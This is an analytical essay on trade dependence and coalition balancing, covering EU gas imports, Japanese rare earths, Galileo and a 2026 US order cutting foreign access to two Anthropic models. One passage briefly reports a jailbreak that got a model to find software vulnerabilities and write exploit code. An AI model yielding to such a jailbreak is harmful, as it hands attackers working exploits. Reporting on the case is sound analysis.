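The United States supplied 58 per cent of the EU's LNG in 2025, about a quarter of all the gas the EU used, according to ACER's *Analysis of the European LNG market developments* (2026). The think tank Strategic Perspectives warns that this may create a new dependence on a single supplier, as Agence Europe's *EU dependence on Russian gas is turning into a dependence on US* reports. The Ecologic Institute's *Europe's Selective Blindness on Gas* criticises the new law for its highly unusual use of "dependency". The word normally means reliance on any dominant supplier, but the law requires plans only for replacing Russian gas.

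By Hirschman's arithmetic, the EU's new dependence on American gas is milder than its old dependence on Russian gas. The United States supplied 26 per cent of the EU's gas imports in 2025. To replace that gas, the EU would have to buy about 36 per cent more from its other suppliers, less than half the increase that losing Russian gas required. Private companies sell the American gas, and tankers from other countries can dock at the same terminals. But Washington licenses gas exports and could restrict them. It has also used access to its own market to sell more gas. In 2025, as part of a deal to limit American tariffs, the EU pledged to buy 750 billion dollars' worth of American energy over three years, although the pledge does not bind any company.

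Europe has also become more exposed to events elsewhere. After the war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for Qatari LNG, the European gas price reached 86.79 euros per megawatt-hour in October 2026, more than double its pre-war level, according to UNN's *The EU increased spending on Russian Arctic LNG to €8.7 billion* (2026). LNG buyers pay the higher price even if their own suppliers deliver every cargo.

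### Other ways to depend less

A state can pay to reduce its losses from a trade cut-off, much as a household buys insurance. The country in the earlier example has an income of 100 and would lose 5 if a dominant power stopped trading with it. If spending 0.5 a year cuts that loss to 2, the spending pays for itself whenever the chance of a cut-off is above one in six. It also makes balancing cheaper, because the country risks losing 2 rather than 5 when it joins a coalition.

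Diversification, or spreading trade over more partners, is the most direct method. Japan bought about 90 per cent of its rare earths from China in 2010, when Chinese shipments stopped for some two months during a dispute over islands. The government then set aside 100 billion yen for recycling, substitutes and foreign mines, and in 2011 a state agency and the trading house Sojitz put 250 million dollars into Lynas, an Australian mining company. A decade later China's share was about 60 per cent. If a supplier with share *s* of a country's purchases disappears, a common model says that the effective price of the good rises by the fraction

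(1 − *s*)^(−1/θ) − 1,

where θ is the trade elasticity. With θ at 2, the rise is 216 per cent when *s* is 90 per cent and 58 per cent when it is 60. But the average conceals goods that Japan still bought almost entirely from China, such as the heavy rare earths dysprosium and terbium, and these are among the materials that China now restricts. The policy also needed patience. Prices collapsed after 2011, the American producer Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015, and Lynas survived partly because its Japanese lenders eased their terms.

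Stockpiles give a dependent state more time to respond if its supply is cut. In 2022 the EU told its members to fill their gas storage to 90 per cent before each winter. Ten billion cubic metres of gas, or about 100 million megawatt-hours, would cost about 3 billion euros at 30 euros per megawatt-hour and 8.7 billion at the October 2026 price. Requiring every country to buy by the same date can push the price up, as Germany and the Netherlands found in 2026 (UNN, *The European Commission wants to abandon the gas rules*, 2026). In December the Commission proposed dropping the target (Euronews, *Brussels set to scrap EU gas storage targets*, 2026). Pre-winter storage was below it, at 75 per cent for the EU and about 62 per cent for Germany, though Poland's was over 90 per cent (UA.News, *European Commission proposes ending 90% gas storage rule after 2027*).

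Building a domestic alternative is expensive when the foreign product is free. The American military runs the satellite navigation system GPS, and until 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. EU governments agreed in 2002 to develop their own system, Galileo, over American objections. They hoped to have it working by 2008, but private investors withdrew and the first services started only in December 2016. By 2020 it had cost roughly 10 billion euros, or a little over 20 euros for each EU resident. In 2004 the two sides agreed to make their signals compatible, so ordinary receivers can use both systems. When Galileo failed for almost a week in July 2019, phones kept using GPS. Some governments now defend spending on national AI models for a similar reason, to avoid depending on foreign ones.

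Joint purchasing lets small buyers negotiate as one large customer. In 2023 the EU opened a platform that collected companies' gas orders and matched more than 40 billion cubic metres with suppliers' offers. The companies then negotiated privately and did not have to report whether they bought any gas, so nobody can show that the platform lowered prices. Pooling orders gives a buyer little extra power when it needs the gas more urgently than the sellers need the sale.

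A state can also threaten to retaliate. The European Commission proposed the Anti-Coercion Instrument in December 2021, when China was blocking Lithuanian goods, and it became law two years later. It allows the EU to answer economic coercion with tariffs, limits on services and investment, or exclusion from public contracts. The Commission normally has four months to examine a case. Member states then decide by qualified majority whether coercion has occurred. This requires at least 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65 per cent of the EU's people, so one dependent member cannot block a response as it can block sanctions. The EU didn't use the instrument in its first two years, even when the United States raised tariffs in 2025. We cannot tell whether the law deterred anyone, but it will deter less if members are visibly afraid to use it.

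### When every state protects itself

"A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation", by Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger, examines what happens when many countries protect themselves at once. In their model, a dominant power offers a service that becomes more useful as more countries use it, such as a payment system. Wide use of the service makes the alternatives worse, so the power can demand larger concessions before a country would rather leave. A country can build a fallback in advance, which weakens the threat against it but draws business away from the common system, making it less useful for everyone else.

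In a hypothetical example of the problem, three countries each gain 10 from a shared payment system and lose 4 through concessions. A fallback takes 1 from its owner, cuts its owner's loss from concessions to 2, and takes 1 from each of the other two countries.

| | Gain from the system | Own fallback | Loss from others' fallbacks | Concessions | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
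| One country builds (its own result) | 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| All three build | 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Each country does better by building, whatever the others do, but all three end up worse off than if nobody had built. If they had agreed on one compatible fallback that did not weaken the shared system, each would have kept 7. Galileo's agreement with GPS comes close to this.

The same model supports moderation because a power's leverage rises steeply as it approaches control of the whole supply. The first steps away from a near-monopoly therefore add the most safety, as in the calculation for Japan's rare earths. Clayton and his co-authors estimate that countries could gain much of the available security with little overall separation by finding second sources for a few critical inputs.

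Self-protection can help other countries. Europe's rush for LNG hurt Pakistan in 2022, but high prices encouraged new plants. In 2025 companies approved 90 billion cubic metres of new annual export capacity, which should lower prices for every buyer. A country that frees itself from a threatening power also becomes a more reliable ally, and its allies benefit without bearing the cost. Governments may therefore spend too little on independence, and the theory of costly fragmentation does not settle how much they should spend.

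The coercing power also bears losses. Up to November 2026, 81 per cent of the Yamal plant's deliveries by volume went to Europe. Its operator, Novatek, has since agreed to sell Vietnam about 500,000 tonnes a year, less than half of what EU ports received in November alone. A power that foresees such losses has reason to promise restraint before its customers start developing alternatives.

### What makes exit fast or slow

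| Case | Change | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, gas by pipeline from Russia | From 55 per cent of gas use to none | About six months |
| Japan, Chinese rare earths | From 90 to 60 per cent of imports | About a decade |
| EU, satellite navigation | From the decision to the first services | More than 14 years |

How hard it is to get out depends most on the product. Many countries sell gas, and German firms could burn Norwegian or American gas in the same furnaces as Russian gas. Japan had to help open a mine and pay for a refinery before it had a second large supplier of rare earths. Galileo, the EU's alternative to GPS, needed rockets, satellites, ground stations and receivers, and was useless until enough of them worked together. Transport also matters. An LNG port can receive gas from any exporter that ships it, whereas a pipeline connects a buyer to particular sellers, which is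 why the EU law gives pipeline customers more time than LNG customers to stop buying Russian gas.

Exit is also quicker and cheaper if the alternative exists before the crisis. Lithuania leased a floating LNG terminal that opened at the end of 2014. Gazprom had already cut its price by about a fifth some months earlier. The terminal looked expensive for years because the country paid for capacity it didn't always need, but in April 2022 Lithuania stopped buying Russian gas altogether. Germany had repeatedly considered a terminal but left it to companies that preferred pipelines, so it had to find floating terminals when other buyers were competing for them.

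The cost of leaving a supplier depends on the world market. In 2022 Europe sought new suppliers when little LNG was available, but by 2025 producers were adding supply at the fastest rate in three years. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz tightened the market again just before the deadline for ending long-term Russian LNG contracts.

Ending dependence takes longer when the people who would bear the cost can block it. BASF and its allies could delay a German embargo on Russian gas, but they had no control over Gazprom's decision to cut off supplies. Hungary's government still won't name a date for ending Russian oil imports, although the country can also receive oil through a pipeline from the Croatian coast.

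## What happened when the United States cut off foreign access to two AI models?

In June 2026 the US government ended foreign access to two American AI models in a single evening. Both were Claude models that Anthropic provides over the internet. By comparison, Gazprom took months to reduce its gas deliveries to Germany to nothing. The US order lasted 18 days. Washington directed it at Anthropic and demanded nothing from other governments, so it is weak evidence about economic coercion, but it does show how quickly a government can cut off its allies' access to an AI model.

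### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Anyone could buy access to Fable 5, because its safeguards blocked most requests that might help an attacker. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations for defensive use, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

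On 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before it supplied either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, 2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an article by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer in a suit over the order. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept working.

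On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. The list covered over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). He could change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and Fable 5 remained unavailable. Four days later he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on standards for future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed.

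### The stated reason and the doubts about it

Lutnick did not explain the danger in his first letter. Anthropic later gave its account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

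If Anthropic is right, the order denied attackers almost nothing. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) explains why a government might act anyway. Nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so officials who wait for proof that a model adds something new may act too late. Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked about that analysis, he pointed to another part of the department.

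Some critics suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, after the company sought to keep the Pentagon from using them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). I think punishment is the weaker explanation. The government also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). It also lifted the order on Anthropic once the company had trained a filter that, by its own figures, stopped Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The dispute may still help explain why the government gave Anthropic a binding order but only made a request to OpenAI.

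### Is an answer an export?

American export controls cover goods, software and technical knowledge that leave the country. They also cover showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, called a deemed export. But a user in Lyon who asks Fable 5 a question receives only an answer. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay on the provider's computers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release of technology is a considerable stretch. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress is considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests the bill's sponsors think the department lacks that power now.

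The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The Harvard essay responds that programmers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export.

Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to every foreigner. Mayer Brown's lawyers call that unprecedented. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, so no court decided whether the order was legal. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

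Lutnick gave no reason for treating Britain like China, but the kind of order he used probably explains much of the decision. According to Kessler, such a letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. So nobody responsible for alliances had to agree. Exempting allies would also have made little difference on the first evening, because Anthropic could not tell a French user from a Russian one.

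### Who lost access, and for how long

AFP reported that the EU regained access to the technology only in September, after months of negotiations. As the table shows, this could be true only of Mythos 5.

| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Anyone | Vetted partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | Anyone | Approved US organisations |
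| September | Anyone | Also the EU's cybersecurity agency |

Even for Mythos 5, "regained" is misleading. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic was about to admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to Project Glasswing, so the agency was still waiting for its first access when the order came. By 10 September it was testing Mythos 5 but did not have the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

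The order was in force for only 18 days of that wait. ENISA and Anthropic also spent months discussing what the agency could do with the model. But on 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over access for its foreign partners, so we cannot tell how much of the later delay the government caused.

ENISA had substitutes from OpenAI, another American company. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA received GPT-5.6-Cyber before Mythos 5. ENISA also received GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. These models would have been little help if the US government had restricted every American model at once.

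Ordinary customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 the same night. They could also turn to open-weight models, whose parameters are published so that anyone with enough computing power can run them without the developer. The Chinese company Z.ai released one, GLM-5.2, the day after the order. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser 2026) treats this and similar launches in Brazil and Japan as replies to Washington, but only their timing or advertising can have been a reply, because nobody trains such a model overnight. Chinese open-weight models were also already growing on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. By the paper's figures, they went from under 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of use among its top models in 2026.

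The best open-weight models were still weaker at the work for which Mythos 5 mattered most. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises a British and American government test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the gap would have been smaller for an ordinary customer, but it could have been about that large for defenders with special access.

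### Europe's answer and its price

G7 leaders met at Evian in France three days after the order. French president Emmanuel Macron discussed with them and the heads of AI companies how "trusted partners" abroad might use the best American models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, wrote that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk' after US AI order* (2026). Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset". Fable 5 returned two weeks after the summit, but the known terms of its return concern only Anthropic's dealings with Washington, and nobody has shown that European complaints helped.

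The European Commission published the EU's main plan for depending less on American technology, the Tech Sovereignty Package, on 3 June, nine days before Lutnick's letter. According to DigiconAsia, the package combines a second Chips Act, a law that sorts cloud and AI services into four levels of sovereignty, a strategy for open-source software and a plan for AI in energy. The Commission had also offered contracts worth up to 180 million euros over six years to supply EU institutions with sovereign cloud services, meaning data centres beyond the reach of foreign governments. Britain had promised up to 500 million pounds for a Sovereign AI Unit.

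Estimates of what the European plans would cost range from the EU's 18 billion euros to 115 billion from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). The CCIA's members include Amazon and Google, which would lose business if European governments moved to European suppliers, so it has an incentive to give a high estimate. Its figure is also more than six times the EU's, which suggests that the two don't measure the same things.

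Both sums are small compared with American spending. Graylin and Rosenwasser expect the largest cloud companies to spend about 725 billion dollars on AI infrastructure in 2026, or 2 billion a day. At that rate, the EU's 18 billion euros would last about ten days and Britain's fund about eight hours. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of leading models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, so a sum that pays for one such model today would cover between an eighth and a fortieth of one three years from now.

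Most states therefore cannot train frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend cheaper protection, such as keeping open-weight models ready and running models on domestic computers. Sylvain Duranton of the Boston Consulting Group told AFP that many European companies already do something similar. They use platforms that offer American, Chinese and European models, and install models on their own servers for the most sensitive work.

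Some European experts want massive joint investment, while others would secure access to American AI through contracts and trade policy, according to The Decoder. A contract with Anthropic alone would not have helped in June, because the company was obeying the US government, which is where a useful guarantee would have to come from.

### Chips in return for distance from China

The June order is mainly evidence about the first step in the argument that trade dependence prevents balancing. Foreign users depended on an American product, and Washington could withdraw it within hours. Washington did not ask foreign governments to change their alignment to get the models back, so none did, and the concessions came from Anthropic.

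The United States has asked for more in return for AI chips. The national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates chairs G42, the country's leading AI company. G42 used equipment from China's Huawei and held shares in Chinese technology companies, and American officials worried that technology sold to it would reach China. In late 2023 its chief executive said G42 would phase out Chinese hardware because it needed American chips and could not work with both sides. It also sold its shares in Chinese companies. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, with an agreement on security standards that both governments supported.

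In May 2025 the two governments announced plans for a very large data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, prevent diversion of the technology, and finance data centres in the United States at least as large as its own. That November the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, or their equivalent, if they met security and reporting requirements.

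The UAE chip deal fits Wagner's bargaining argument better than the June order does, because each side gave something up to get what it wanted. The UAE's concession also concerned the rivalry between the United States and China, but it was limited to technology. The country joined BRICS, a group that includes China and Russia, in January 2024, and its air force trained with China's that summer. It had also hosted American forces for decades, so the chips did not create its security ties with Washington.

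## Would reliance on a dominant AI provider prevent balancing?

Washington used access to AI chips to get the UAE's leading AI company to give up Chinese equipment. Access to AI models might be a strong enough lever to keep states out of a balancing coalition altogether. An AI provider is a company that sells access to models running on computers it controls or rents. Reliance on one provider would prevent balancing against it or its home government only if four premises hold.

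1. Many of the states that might form a coalition rely on the same provider.
2. The substitutes are much worse for the work that matters.
3. The provider or its home government can credibly threaten to stop the service.
4. The states need the same service in order to resist, because their defence, intelligence, programming and planning run on it.

The fourth premise makes AI different from tobacco. In the earlier example, a country gained security worth 9 from balancing, spent 3 on arms and risked trade worth 5, so balancing was worthwhile even if the trade was certain to stop. If a cut-off also weakened the country's army, reducing the security gain to 6 and raising the cost of arms to 5, the country would lose 4 with a cut-off and still gain 6 without one. Balancing would then be worthwhile only if the chance of a cut-off was below 60 per cent.

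### One company or one government?

Few large organisations depend on a single AI company. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI, surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025, and 37 per cent said they used five or more models, up from 29 per cent a year earlier, though some of those models may come from the same company. The leading company has also changed often. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each held first place on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' blind votes, at some point between March 2024 and March 2025.

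However, all four companies are American, and the US government can give each of them orders. The first premise is therefore weak for any one company but much stronger for the United States, at least among customers who want the best closed models. The US government wants to keep this position. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) describes a US programme to export everything from data centres to applications, so that other countries do not turn to China.

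Dependence on a company differs from dependence on a state because a company mostly wants revenue and protection for its technology, and only a government is likely to care which alliance a customer joins. But a company can still limit a government's control over its own affairs. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, compare the "sovereign" data centres and models that companies now sell to governments with the concessions that gave Western oil companies exclusive rights over land in the Middle East. They acknowledge that the oil was already in the host country, whereas AI companies bring the product with them. This makes the AI customer's position weaker, because oil states eventually nationalised their wells, but a government that seized a data centre would get the machines and not the company's next model.

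### How good are the substitutes, and how long do they keep?

Open-weight models are the main alternative to American services. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that they trailed the best models by about three months on its general capabilities index. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate of six to nine months. European companies are roughly a year behind, according to Andreas Liebl in The Recursive's *Back Europe's AI frontrunners and create a pull effect for everyone else*.

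A short average lag can hide a large gap on a particular task. In the simulated cyberattack test described earlier, the open-weight model Kimi K3 did much worse than the strongest closed models. An office that drafts letters could change models with little loss, but a cyber command might not be able to.

Buyers cannot stockpile a closed model as they can coal. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that outside software would lose access to GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) notes that versions customers had adapted to their own work would stop on the same day. These were routine retirements with six months' warning and better replacements, but customers could not keep the old models. In June, the US order on Anthropic gave customers no warning.

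A government can keep using an open-weight model for as long as it has computers to run it, but the model will become outdated. If a state's model was seven months behind the frontier and nobody released another open-weight model, the state would be nineteen months behind a year later. New open-weight models come from a few developers, who depend on suppliers themselves. Reflection, an American open-weight company, rents computing power from SpaceX for 150 million dollars a month, and either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice after the first three months, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026).

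The table compares these products on the conditions that Hirschman thought made a partner afraid to lose the trade.

| Condition | Traded goods | Closed model over the internet | Open-weight model on the user's computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed to stop supply | Days to months | Minutes | Nobody can remove a copy already held |
| Stocks | Often months of supply | None | The copy lasts but falls behind |
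| Time needed to switch | Weeks for coal, a decade for rare earths | Hours for simple uses, longer for systems built around one model | Similar, but the user chooses when |
| Domestic constituency | Exporters and importers | Firms and ministries that use it daily | Users, who have little reason to please the developer |

AI customers also get a lot from the service for what they pay. On 1 December 2026 OpenAI charged 10 dollars for a million tokens (roughly 750,000 English words) of output from GPT-6.2 Sol. By Wagner's reasoning, if a provider charged as much as the service was worth to its customers, they would lose nothing by being cut off, so its government could not use a cutoff as a threat. Competition keeps prices low, so customers would lose a lot if every American provider stopped serving them, but little if only one did.

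Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, model how much of this exposure a state should accept. The state chooses its openness to foreign AI, *O*, between 0 and 1. Openness brings a benefit of *g* · ln(1 + *kO*), which grows ever more slowly, and a cost of exposure of *pO*. If the state gives the benefit a weight of one half and the cost a weight of one, the best choice is

*O* = *g*/(2*p*) − 1/*k*.

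With *g* at 1 and *k* at 4, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the best openness from 0.75 to 0.375, so a fairly modest increase in the perceived danger halves the reliance a careful government would choose. But individual firms and ministries usually decide which AI to buy, and they have little reason to consider the danger to the country.

### Would anyone stop the service?

A provider that cuts off customers loses sales and gives other customers a reason to look elsewhere. James Lewis of CEPA, a think tank in Washington, wrote after the June order that European and Asian customers were already looking for less erratic suppliers. He thought open models appealed to customers partly because no country could suddenly ban their use. A government that wants the world to use American AI therefore has reason not to threaten its customers often. But it would care much less about lost sales if it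 faced a hostile coalition, so the threat is most credible when balancing matters.

AI companies have also moved to cut service to customers that a rival had bought or was reported to be buying. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of its direct supply of models to Windsurf, a programming tool, with less than five days' notice, after reports that OpenAI would buy it. On 14 August 2026 SpaceX, which already owned Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its 60-billion-dollar purchase of Cursor, another programming tool. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end its supply of models to Cursor on 12 November and provide no new ones in the meantime.

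OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms. It cited Musk's admission under oath that xAI had broken them. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, xAI did so by training its own models on OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI could cancel its contract with Cursor after a change of owner.

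Cursor had little to fear from losing access to OpenAI's models. Its chief executive said they served about 5 per cent of its users' traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. By Hirschman's arithmetic, the other models would have had to handle about 5 per cent more traffic. Users could also have reached OpenAI's models through their own OpenAI accounts, Microsoft or Amazon. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's rivals, promised to keep adding computing power for Claude in Cursor.

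OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. It extended access at the deadline and announced a new agreement on 2 December (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Grok Build, SpaceX's new name for Cursor, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, and the agreement adds protections on how customers may use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms (The Standard, 2026, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*). Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats unconfirmed guesses that OpenAI wanted revenue before going public and that SpaceX wanted OpenAI as a data-centre customer.

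SpaceX kept Cursor, so the threat did not reverse Cursor's change of sides. If OpenAI gained anything, it was better terms for its own technology. Similarly, governments that depended on trade with China conceded more readily on commercial matters than on sovereignty.

### Resisting with someone else's tools

Ukraine provides the best evidence on the fourth premise, although the service it lost was American intelligence, not an AI model. On 5 March 2025, days after suspending military aid, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine to push it towards peace talks with Russia. On 11 March Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States restored both. Ukraine gave way within a week on a matter it cared about deeply, whereas China did not get a comparable concession from Australia in four years. The weapons probably mattered as much as the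 intelligence. Ukraine also kept fighting Russia, and it was balancing against Russia rather than the United States, its protector.

Armed forces are starting to depend on American AI too. In 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven, a system from the American company Palantir that helps officers analyse battlefield data. But soldiers, artillery and nuclear weapons still work without a language model, and an army can run open-weight models on its own machines. Today, losing a provider would slow most armies but not disarm them. That could change if armies came to rely on AI to plan operations or control large numbers of drones.

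Reliance on American AI could prevent balancing only by states that might otherwise resist the United States or a country it favours. Poland wants American help against Russia, so its reliance on American AI gives it one more reason to join the coalition it already prefers. Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* observes that Eastern European governments, which need American troops, might yield to Washington in a dispute over AI. In that case, most of the American leverage would come from the troops, and AI would add to it.

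### What a provider can see and change

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes two ways a government can use a network against its members. Many networks run through a few hubs, and a government with authority over a hub can cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect) or monitor what passes through it (the panopticon effect). The United States has done both with SWIFT, the messaging network banks use. After the September 11 attacks, it searched SWIFT's records for terrorist financing, and in 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

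Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are losing their value as a chokepoint because smugglers evade the controls and developers get more from less hardware. It suggests also limiting what users may ask a model and checking who they are. These rules would move the chokepoint from chips to AI services. They would also strengthen the panopticon effect, because providers would have to examine their users more closely.

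An AI provider may receive a buyer's plans directly, whereas a coal seller learns little about them. A foreign ministry that asks a model to compare two draft treaties reveals that it is considering both. Under a 2018 law, American courts can require American companies to hand over data they hold abroad. Some contracts forbid the provider from storing questions, and a ministry that runs a model on its own computers sends nothing to the provider. Without such protection, a dominant power could learn of a coalition before it formed and pressure its members before they had help from one another.

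A provider can also change what the customer receives. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it used a weaker model to answer requests that looked like attempts to copy Fable 5, without telling the user. The Stimson Center reports that researchers protested, and that Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible on 11 June, two days after the release. Users may not notice slightly worse advice as easily as a customs officer can detect a short shipment of coal by weighing it. Models can also contradict a government's views unintentionally. Yew and colleagues recount how GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands as disputed between South Korea and Japan, which contradicted Seoul's position and encouraged Koreans to build their own models. Nobody has shown that a provider deliberately biased its advice to a foreign government, but such bias would be hard to detect.

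### What the dependent states could withhold

American AI companies depend on other countries too.

| Resource | Main holders | How soon its loss would hurt | Limits as leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the most advanced kind | Years, though sooner without spare parts and servicing | They contain American parts, so US export rules reach them |
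| Memory for AI chips | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea | Weeks or months | Micron, an American company, also makes it |
| Energy and sites | Gulf states and other hosts of data centres | At once, but only for that site | Companies can move work elsewhere |
| Foreign revenue | Customers everywhere | Months | Each customer is small |

Most of these countermeasures take longer to hurt than losing access to an AI model, which Washington can cut off in an evening. If the Dutch stopped delivering chipmaking machines, American companies would still have the chips they had already bought. Withholding supplies would work better if South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands acted together, but all four rely on American military protection. In peacetime, this counter-leverage may be more useful for deterring Washington from starting a dispute than in the dispute itself.

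A state could also threaten to change suppliers. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* advises countries other than the United States and China to keep as much economic and military leverage as they can, insist on the same commercial terms as American companies, and be ready to side with China if Washington denies them the AI they need for their security. If a government did switch sides, the American attempt to use its dependence would have shrunk the American coalition. CEPA's *Europe Dominates AI's Plumbing* calls turning to China a catastrophic mistake because Beijing would use the new dependence for political coercion. That is a serious objection to Chinese cloud services and equipment, but it applies less to open-weight models, which Beijing cannot switch off once someone has downloaded them.

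### Leicht's bargain and Caffarra's reply

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wants middle powers to trade what they have for access. In *The Moonshot*, he writes that the June order cut off American allies as "mere collateral damage of domestic U.S. policy", so protest would achieve little. He thinks countries can still build leverage, negotiate secure access and make the American industry depend on them. According to guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, Leicht estimates that a rival frontier laboratory would cost a coalition 500 billion dollars, and its members would have to withstand American pressure throughout. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) instead advise middle powers to compete at adopting frontier AI in their governments and industries. In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Leicht warns against "simply bandwagoning" and recommends ties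 based on mutual dependence, because shared values have not kept alliances stable.

The competition economist Cristina Caffarra argued against this approach in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (November 2026), a response to an essay on Leicht's site. By her account, the essay proposes that America build the models while Europe supplies factories and industrial data. She replies that profits go to the side with more bargaining power, and that this power depends on having other options. A factory that has built its operations around one American model no longer has those options. She adds that contracts rarely survive changed circumstances, and that an embedded model would take in a firm's trade secrets, prices and correspondence. She argues that Europe has already accepted such a bargain with search engines and app stores, and that the promised fair terms did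 not last.

A simple bargaining model shows where they disagree. Suppose a factory earns 70 with an open-weight model and 100 with a frontier model, before it pays the provider, and the two sides split the extra 30 equally. The factory keeps 85. Once it has integrated the model, going back costs *c*, so its alternative is worth only 70 − *c*. If the parties renegotiate on the same principle, the factory keeps

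85 − *c*/2.

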